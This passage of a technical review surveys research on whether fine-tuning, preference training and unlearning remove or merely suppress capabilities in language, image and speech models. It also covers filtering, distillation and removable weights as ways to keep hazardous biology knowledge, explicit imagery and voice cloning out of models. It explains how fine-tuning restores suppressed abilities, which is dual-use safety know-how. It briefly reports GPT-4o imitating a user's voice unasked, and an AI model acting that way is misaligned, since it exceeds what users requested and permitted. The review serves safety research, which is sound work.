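Fast relearning shows that a network has kept most of a capability, but not where the capability is stored or what suppresses it. Researchers have looked for both in weights and activations, mostly in small networks and language models. In most of the cases studied, training had left the mechanism behind the capability largely intact and changed something around it.

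### Fine-tuning as a thin change

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they took a network that could count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count b. In some fine-tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer either by learning to count b or by still counting a and adding one.

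Jain and colleagues call a small addition to an intact ability a wrapper. A network that had rarely counted b in pre-training mostly learned a wrapper when it was fine-tuned to count b at a low learning rate. They searched for the neurons whose deletion most improved the old task, counting a. Deleting 5 to 15 of them was enough for the network to count a again, and its accuracy on b fell accordingly.

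The design favours this result, because adding one to an existing count is an unusually easy way to do the new task. When the data lacked this shortcut and the learning rate was higher, the compiled network's attention did shift away from the letter a.

Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again alongside a never-trained control. Four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of stories before this retraining, so they had little to recover. The other two started at 12%, the same as the control. After 30 steps they had reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories and that the two models led the control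 by only two to four stories, so the counting experiments are the stronger evidence for wrappers.

### Preference training and toxic text

A change can also be thin without being confined to a few neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how GPT-2 medium, a small language model, learned to avoid toxic text. In each feed-forward block, neuron i has a key kᵢ, which determines when it responds, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the network's running state x:

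output = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here σ is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. Lee, Bai and colleagues found the 128 values closest in direction to toxic language. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair, here a harmless continuation rather than a toxic one. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

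The weights had hardly changed, and every parameter, including the toxic values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Small changes in many earlier neurons had added up to a shift in the running state, which now matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, so those neurons responded more weakly. Enlarging just seven of the keys raised toxicity to 0.458, about where it had started.

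Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this explanation was incomplete. In four untreated language models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to the levels found after DPO. This reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, whereas it should have reproduced most of the effect if DPO worked mainly by quietening those neurons. The rest came from slight shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Just over half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, for a net reduction.

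Given this correction, enlarging the seven keys shows that the toxic neurons still work, but not that DPO acted mainly by avoiding them. Doing so could bring toxicity back even if DPO had mainly reduced it in another way. Both studies still support the conclusion that the toxic values stayed in the model, since Yang, Sondej and colleagues also found similarities of 0.99 between the values before and after training.

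Lee, Bai and colleagues suggest that their change was spread out, while Jain and colleagues' wrappers were concentrated, because DPO includes a term that penalises departures from the original model's behaviour and ordinary fine-tuning does not. They did not test this explanation.

### Two features on one axis

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share directions. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied how this sharing affects suppression in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then estimates all 16 from them.

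Suppose a network stores features A and B in a single number, h = a − b, where a and b are their strengths, between 0 and 1. Its output for A is max(0, h), and its output for B is max(0, −h). A linear edit that deletes B's direction has to set h to zero, which deletes A too. The network can instead lower B's bias, a constant added before negative values are set to zero, so that B's output becomes max(0, −h − 1), which is always zero.

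| Input | h | Original outputs (A, B) | Direction deleted (A, B) | B's bias lowered (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, strength 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| Only B, strength 0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The lowered bias silences B alone, but h is still −0.6 when B is present, and resetting the bias brings B back.

If the two directions share an axis only partly, a linear edit can remove B and still preserve A. Let ρ be the cosine between the directions. Deleting B's direction alone leaves A with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, or 44% when ρ is −0.9. An edit that removes B and preserves A exactly must stretch some other inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 for the same ρ. Networks sometimes learn nearly opposite directions on their own. This happened in 13 of 240 training runs when A and B could occur together freely, and in 116 of 240 when they never did.

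In the main sweep, Samanta and colleagues trained 1,500 networks, 100 at each of 15 angles between A and B. They fixed the part that encodes the input and trained the rest to keep B's output small. They measured detection by AUC, here the probability that B's output is higher for a random input containing B than for one without it. In the 100 networks where A and B had opposite directions, the AUC after suppression was 0.505, about chance. Restoring the bias saved before suppression raised it to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 such networks, the AUC before suppression was 0.853.

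The recovery was useful but incomplete. At a threshold with a 1.1% false-alarm rate, the restored networks detected B in only 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. The AUC after restoration was 0.810 to 0.817 at every angle, so this kind of hiding does not depend on a shared axis. A shared axis only worsens the trade-offs of deletion.

Another intervention raised B's output without recovering B. Samanta and colleagues replaced the cut-off with an absolute value, so a negative hidden score produces an output equal to its distance below zero. In the example above, the score is −1.8 for the input with only A and −0.4 for the input with only B, so the output is larger when B is absent. The AUC fell to 0.159. An experimenter who tested only inputs containing B would have seen a stronger output and reported a recovery.

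Holding the encoder fixed guaranteed that the networks kept their internal representation of B. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias no longer helped (AUC 0.501), and B's encoding shrank to about a hundredth of its former size. It shrank almost as much when they trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's output. B was independent of the other 15 features, so its contribution to the shared numbers was noise that made those features harder to reconstruct.

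Ordinary training can thus either preserve a hidden feature or weaken it. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large language models behave like their network. The restoration also requires a bias saved from an earlier version of the network.

### Neurons that hold an answer down

Unlearning can also add a counterweight to knowledge that is still active. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

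influence = activation × gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation

A neuron with a positive value makes the answer more likely, and one with a negative value makes it less likely. Erasing knowledge should reduce the positive influences, whereas hiding it can leave them unchanged and increase the negative ones.

In one study, researchers made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 forget facts about celebrities. With most of the unlearning methods they tried, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons behind this growth in negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons". With the gradient difference method, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which words the model connects.

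Yang, Kim and colleagues found further evidence for this account by translating intermediate activations into word probabilities and comparing the right answer with a random wrong one. In a model that had lost the fact, the right answer would have the higher probability half the time. After training with gradient difference, it did so only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. A rate that far below chance means the network must still contain information about which answer is right.

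Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss:

loss = unlearning loss + λ Σ ‖influence before the step − influence after the step‖

The sum covers only neurons with negative influence. The penalty discourages the model from making that influence more negative, so the model has to lower the answer's probability by weakening the neurons that support the answer.

The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on 10% of the forgotten facts, 30% of them, or 1,000 general instructions. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts not used in retraining. KLUE is an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

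| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, instructions | Qwen 2.5, 10% | Qwen 2.5, 30% | Qwen 2.5, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
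| KLUE | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 47.9% | 22.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

SSIUU did best in every column, but the scores are hard to interpret because every method started at 0%, although guessing gives 33%. Each question had three options, and the researchers left out any question that the unlearned model had answered correctly by luck. A model with no knowledge could rise to 33% just by changing its guesses, so none of the Llama results for general instructions is evidence of recovery. SSIUU's scores are all below chance, which could mean that the facts are gone or that the model's wrong answers barely changed. Several percentages also match fractions such as 13/19 and 1/21, which suggests that those scores come from only about 20 questions.

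The results on TOFU's invented authors are easier to interpret. The score measures how much of the correct answer the model reproduces, and Llama scored 90 before unlearning. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised the score from 18 to 32 with SSIUU, and to between 44 and 88 with the other methods. SSIUU evidently makes recovery harder, but without a control model that was never trained on the facts, it is unclear how much of the rise with SSIUU is recovery.

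### The limits of probes

Several of these studies rely on probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. The network may still not use that information, because the probe that reads it is trained separately and is not part of the network.

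Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, demonstrated the gap between decoding a feature and controlling it in VoxCPM2, a voice-cloning model. They trained probes to tell 30 speakers apart at different layers. For each of 60 ordered pairs of speakers, they then added the difference between the two speakers' activations to the activations for the first speaker's voice sample. An edit succeeded if the output became more like the second speaker and ended up closer to the second speaker than to the first.

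| Layer | Probe accuracy, voice sample | Successful edits | Probe accuracy, final position | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 60 of 60 | 63.7% | 1 of 60 |
| 3 | 96.3% | 52 of 60 | 90.0% | 4 of 60 |
| 7 | 97.0% | 0 of 60 | 93.3% | 7 of 60 |

The probe was most accurate where no edit to the voice sample's activations succeeded. Edits at layer 7 fail because it is the last layer of that part of the model, and only the final position's activations go on to the part that generates sound. The speaker's identity is still present at the other positions, but no later computation uses it. Layer 5 is more informative because two more layers follow it. In a smaller test with 25 pairs, no edit there succeeded either, although the probe was about as accurate as elsewhere.

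Random edits of the same size at layer 0 changed the voice to the intended one in at most one of the 60 pairs, so the direction of the edit mattered. Listeners also compared the directed edit with an equally large one in an unrelated direction, and in 72% of trials they judged the directed edit closer to the intended speaker.

Speaker identity can also reach the output by a route that a probe does not examine. In dots.tts, another voice-cloning model, the part that generates sound receives a speaker embedding directly, as well as activations from the language model. Probes could identify speakers from those activations with up to 53% accuracy, against 3% by chance, but no edit to the activations produced the intended voice. Removing the embedding cut similarity to the original speaker from 0.849 to 0.006.

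Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, found a similar gap for other properties of speech. In six models, probes using random directions in the activations predicted properties such as pitch and loudness about as well as more principled methods did. But adding those directions to the activations during generation barely changed those properties.

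A failed probe is also weak evidence of removal. In networks where Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train, a linear probe detected B with an AUC of 0.511, close to chance. A more flexible probe made of decision trees reached 0.722, so a trace of B had survived. The trace was fragile, since slight noise in the activations reduced the second probe's AUC to 0.502.

### Speaker features in speech models

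Direct studies of speech models suggest that they represent voices largely through features that many speakers share. Diwan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-TTS. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Of the first 92 features that passed their checks, 72 represented groups of speakers defined by both timbre and accent, such as British female narrators. Eventually 684 features passed, and the median feature responded to 26 speaker labels.

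These descriptions are approximate. Google's Gemini model wrote and checked them. When people judged a sample, the descriptions that had passed Gemini's check matched the recordings 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Diwan and colleagues point out that timbre may be easier for Gemini to recognise than other properties, which would inflate timbre's share.

Some aspects of speech are more separable. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) changed one feature in CosyVoice3, which raised a classifier's estimate that the speaker was male from 63% to 94% or lowered it to 6%, depending on the direction of the change. Changing another feature lengthened the speech from 4.0 seconds to 10.6 or shortened it to 2.8, with the same words. But a whole concept can involve much more of the network. In *AudioSAE*,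 Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept from Whisper and HuBERT, which analyse speech instead of generating it.

Editing a voice seems to disrupt the words more at some places in a model than at others. Zheng and colleagues' edits to the voice sample at layer 0 of VoxCPM2 left the word error rate unchanged, while edits of the same size at the final position raised it by about 11 percentage points. In dots.tts, the corresponding edits to the first layer of the language model made nearly half the words wrong.

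### Predictions for voice imitation

None of these studies compares a speech model before and after speaker unlearning, so applying them to that case is inference. If a person's voice is a combination of features that other voices share, the network has no separate part to delete. Weakening those features would also impair imitation of similar voices, much as deleting B's direction harms A, unless the edit applied only to certain requests, as in TruS. It would be easier for the network to learn to detect the combination and respond differently. After Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), Voicebox stopped imitating ten people but still imitated others who sounded like them, which fits this explanation.

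Further training on other speakers is also unlikely to gradually erase the forgotten voice. In Samanta and colleagues' network, training the other outputs weakened B because B was independent of them. But voices are not independent, because the model needs many of the same features to imitate the people it retains. Training on those people should therefore preserve the features. This may be why the first speaker's voice could return when Voicebox forgot a second.

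Researchers could test this by measuring influence in Voicebox as Yang, Kim and colleagues did in Llama, using similarity to the forgotten speaker instead of the probability of an answer. They would compare the model before and after TGU, and include a control trained for the same number of steps on retain speakers alone. If TGU works by suppression, negative influence should grow while positive influence mostly remains. The negative influence should then shrink as training on a second speaker brings back the forgotten speaker's voice. If the voice returned without that change, suppressing neurons would not be the explanation.

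## Models that never learned the capability

Later training rarely removes an ability from a model's weights, so some researchers try to prevent the model from learning it. The simplest way is to leave the relevant material out of the pre-training data.

### Filtering text before pre-training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left one training set whole and filtered others to remove biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. A keyword search cleared every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was more than 90% of the documents. For one model, the researchers removed everything the search had flagged, or 8% to 9% of the documents. For another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and cleared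 about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the benchmark's questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

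O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

A filtered model is in effect its own never-trained control, so R is 1 by construction if the filter missed nothing. The important measure is then how much training the model needs to learn the subject from nothing. Here it needs at least a fair amount, but the 300-million-token run used only about 0.05% as much data as the models' earlier training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good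 training data to be harder to get than the extra computing time, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a certain paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations for harmful text, prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

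O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not broad tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke.

### Filtering single words, and training against what is left

A document filter can miss a few relevant sentences in a document about something else, and models can learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject while trying to preserve knowledge of biology.

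The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on token-filtered data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made models more likely to refuse questions about the filtered subject after refusal training. This runs against the objection that a model may need training on a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. It could apparently learn to refuse questions about unfamiliar material. However, filtered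 models were worse at telling medical fields apart, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed medical documents that made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Losses are relative to an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse predictions. The last column shows how much medical text from PubMed each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did.

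| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With the filtered model as the control, R for DETER is about 0.05. A ratio that low usually means that a procedure has damaged the model. DETER has in a sense done so, but the damage is mainly to medicine, which is harder to teach to this model than to one trained without the medical documents.

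A hundred thousand tokens, however, is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little text for a model to learn medicine from. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages rather than PubMed articles, so the filtered model could probably catch up with it on this measure largely by adapting to the style of a medical paper. The medical questions are a better test of knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 0.08% of the length of pre-training, or about 16 million tokens, and by then DETER's advantage over token filtering on those questions had disappeared.

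### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

Filtering doesn't help a developer who has already trained the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a suppressed model to train a new one that lacks the ability. They did this through distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

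In their most informative experiment, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then used the English-only model as an ideal teacher, training two students to copy its outputs on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the teacher almost perfectly, so their ordinary outputs were nearly indistinguishable. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the student from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model, for which Korean was entirely new. A second experiment, which tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

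The difference comes from where each student's weights began. Let Y be a fact the teacher has learned to hide, X the text used for distillation, and O the teacher's outputs on that text. A student that starts from random weights can get information about Y only from X and O, so its final weights θ satisfy

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(X, O; Y)

Here I is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. If neither the text nor the outputs reveal Y, the student cannot contain it, even if the teacher's weights still do. This limit does not apply to a student that starts from the old weights, because they are another source of information. In practice the text may well contain the forbidden material. Training still puts little pressure on the student to learn it, because the student is trained to match the teacher's suppressed predictions about the text rather than to predict the text itself.

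No ideal teacher exists for a real model, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The fresh students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data. The result depended on how well unlearning had suppressed the ability in the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned by maximising the uncertainty of its answers got 80% of the retained problems right and only 1.3% of the forgotten ones. A teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

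Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and letting distillation repair it:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. A higher α made the repair take longer and the ability return more slowly. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

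The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied a mild version of the method, with α = 0.25, to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark by nearly five points, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. They suspect the cause was too little repair, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

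Researchers have also applied distillation to models that read images. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fine-tuning on 20% of the forgotten pictures raised accuracy on questions about the forgotten material only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Distillation alone may not explain such a result, since in the Korean experiment copying a good teacher did not help the student that kept its old weights.

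### Weights designed for removal

A developer may want a capability for some users and not for others. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which weights each part of the training data changes, so that the developer can later delete the weights that hold knowledge of an unwanted subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tried it on a model with 254 million parameters that learned from English Wikipedia. They reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology. Biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them. At the end they set them to zero. They then counted the tokens of biology text each model needed to reach the performance of one trained on everything:

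| Method | Tokens needed | R |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million | 6.5 |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 0.9 |
| Reserved weights, deleted | 92 million | 0.9 |

The control for R here is the model trained without biology articles. By this measure, deleting the reserved weights counts as removal, whereas RMU left the model more than six times closer to the knowledge than the control was.

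The method also tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. When Shilov and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the data to be forgotten, training on it still mostly changed the reserved weights, because those weights already handled similar material. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from the mislabelled examples. However, the method slowed the learning of everything else by about 6%.

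Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own small module. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. It needed one training run, whereas separate filtered models would have required five. With a module switched off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and this held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The recovery test was fairly mild, however, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues expect more training to restore part of the ability, as it would in a filtered model.

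The methods above have to be applied during pre-training, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge out of models that already had it. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. They added new experts and trained them on hazardous text, while training the original experts only on general text. Then they deleted the new experts and applied RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remained. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. After a further 250 million tokens of ordinary training, it rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone.

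That comparison is more relevant to a developer than to someone worried about published weights. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer puts the new experts back for the additional training and deletes them again before release, so any hazardous knowledge the training strengthens can end up in parts that the public never receives. A person who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it doesn't have those experts to absorb the knowledge. The final cleaning with RMU also suggests that some of the knowledge had stayed in the original weights, and RMU on its own has not resisted fine-tuning well.

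### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, the best-known filtered image generator, in November 2022. Users soon noticed that it produced fewer explicit pictures and no longer imitated certain artists. According to Fortune (2022), only the drop in explicit pictures came from cleaning the training data. The technology site The Decoder reports that Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque attributed the loss of artists' styles to a new text encoder. The artists' work was still in the data, so the loss was not a case of a model that had never learned a style.

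The filter used an automatic detector that estimates the probability that each picture is explicit. Microsoft lists the cut-off as 0.1 on its page for version 2.1 and calls it conservative. But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) describes version 2.1, released weeks after 2.0, as having "less restrictive dataset filtering", so the figure may date from version 2.0.

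Even the stricter filter was far from complete, and in Gandikota and colleagues' test it left more nudity than concept erasure did. Mostaque told critics that users could fine-tune explicit material back in. He defended the filter by saying that nobody could explain why a public model should contain both explicit images and images of children.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) examined the other half of that combination, filtering out children. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow recommendations to keep children out of training sets that include adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested a harmless substitute for the forbidden images and found that filtering made the substitute somewhat harder to produce, but far from impossible. The best of more than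 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. An earlier model trained without any pictures of people did not produce people, but few users would accept that limitation.

To test what a perfect filter would achieve, they also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out before the cartoon character Sprigatito existed and so could not have been trained on pictures of it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering gives published weights no protection.

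This is too harsh if the alternative is concept erasure. The erased celebrities described earlier came back after training on pictures of other people, whereas teaching a model Sprigatito required pictures of Sprigatito. Anyone adding a forbidden concept to a filtered model also needs examples of it. An image search will supply them for a cartoon character, but they are harder to get when they are rare or illegal to possess. Needing examples offers little protection when the model can form the concept by combining permitted concepts.

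### Speech models without voice imitation

Leaving particular speakers out of the training data does not prevent voice imitation. The retrained Voicebox could still imitate those speakers from a sample of their voice, much as the model in O'Brien and colleagues' test could draw on the abstracts for the biology it had not been trained on.

A developer would have to prevent the model from learning the skill of copying, which comes from almost every recording in which someone keeps talking. Let V be the voice of the audio to be predicted, P the earlier audio, x the text and s any other description of the voice, such as a speaker's number. The model gains nothing from listening to the voice in P if

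I(V; P | x, s) = 0

In ordinary recordings, P almost completely determines V, so training rewards imitation at every step. The condition can hold if V never varies or if s already determines V.

The cleanest design has a single output voice. The model would hear thousands of people, but every reply in its training data would be in the same voice, and the developer would never train it to predict the users' side of the conversation. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, but only in post-training, and with several preset voices and a sample for the model to copy. A developer who did this from the start could not use most existing speech to train the model's output. The developer could use a voice-cloning system to convert other recordings to the chosen voice, but they would probably lose some of the accents and expression that make speech sound natural. The finished model could not offer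 a choice of voices or play several characters in a story.

Speaker numbers would preserve some choice of voice, as in the Google model that Morioka and colleagues fine-tuned, but the method becomes riskier with thousands of speakers. A speaker number does not record whether someone had a cold that day or sat far from the microphone, so the model would still benefit from using the earlier audio. Wrong labels would further reward imitation, and GPT-2's French suggests that the model might learn to imitate from very little data.

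Developers could also cut up recordings so that the speaker always changes between the sample and the speech to be predicted. This removes the incentive to copy the sample, but a model that generates audio piece by piece must also keep its own voice consistent. If it learns to do this by using its earlier output, it has learned to continue a voice, and it could continue the user's voice when a change of turn is badly marked. A single fixed voice avoids the problem because the model can store that voice in its weights.

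Developers can also keep the user's voice out of the input. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) points out that turning speech into text and synthesising it again removes the speaker's voiceprint completely. Voice assistants built from a speech recogniser, a text model and a synthesiser work this way, but they lose the user's tone, hesitation and laughter. Semantic tokens like AudioLM's, which leave out most of the speaker's identity, might preserve more of these.

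Such a barrier counts as removal only if the part that generates speech is also unable to imitate a voice. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) disguises speakers by giving the cloning model XTTSv2 their words and an invented voice. This requires no retraining, and the model can still clone anyone whose sample it receives.

Distillation would let a developer start from an existing speech model. That model, the teacher, would answer many users in one fixed voice, and an untrained student model would learn only from those answers. If the teacher imitated a user's voice in one conversation in a million, the student would see almost no examples of imitation. The teacher's voice sample would have to be left out of the student's input, or the student would learn to copy the voice in the sample. Removable weights look less promising because they depend on labelling the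 data that teaches the unwanted skill, and nearly all the training data teaches voice imitation.

None of the speech studies above trains a conversational model this way and tests whether it can imitate voices. Labelled voices and text-based assistants are partial precedents, but neither shows how natural a model would sound under these restrictions if it heard the user directly. A test could use the measure Δ proposed for Qwen3-Omni, which compares how similar each answer sounds to the questioner with how similar it sounds to other people. The experimenter would then fine-tune the model on ordinary recordings of many speakers and test it on new speakers.

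A speech model that never learned to imitate voices would probably learn eventually if someone trained it to, and the data would be easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues could hope that a shortage of specialised text would hold people back, but tens of thousands of hours of audiobooks are freely available, as are models that already clone voices. Leaving out the capability would therefore do little against deliberate fraud. It would be far more useful against accidents like GPT-4o's, in which the model imitated a user's voice although nobody had asked it to or changed its weights.
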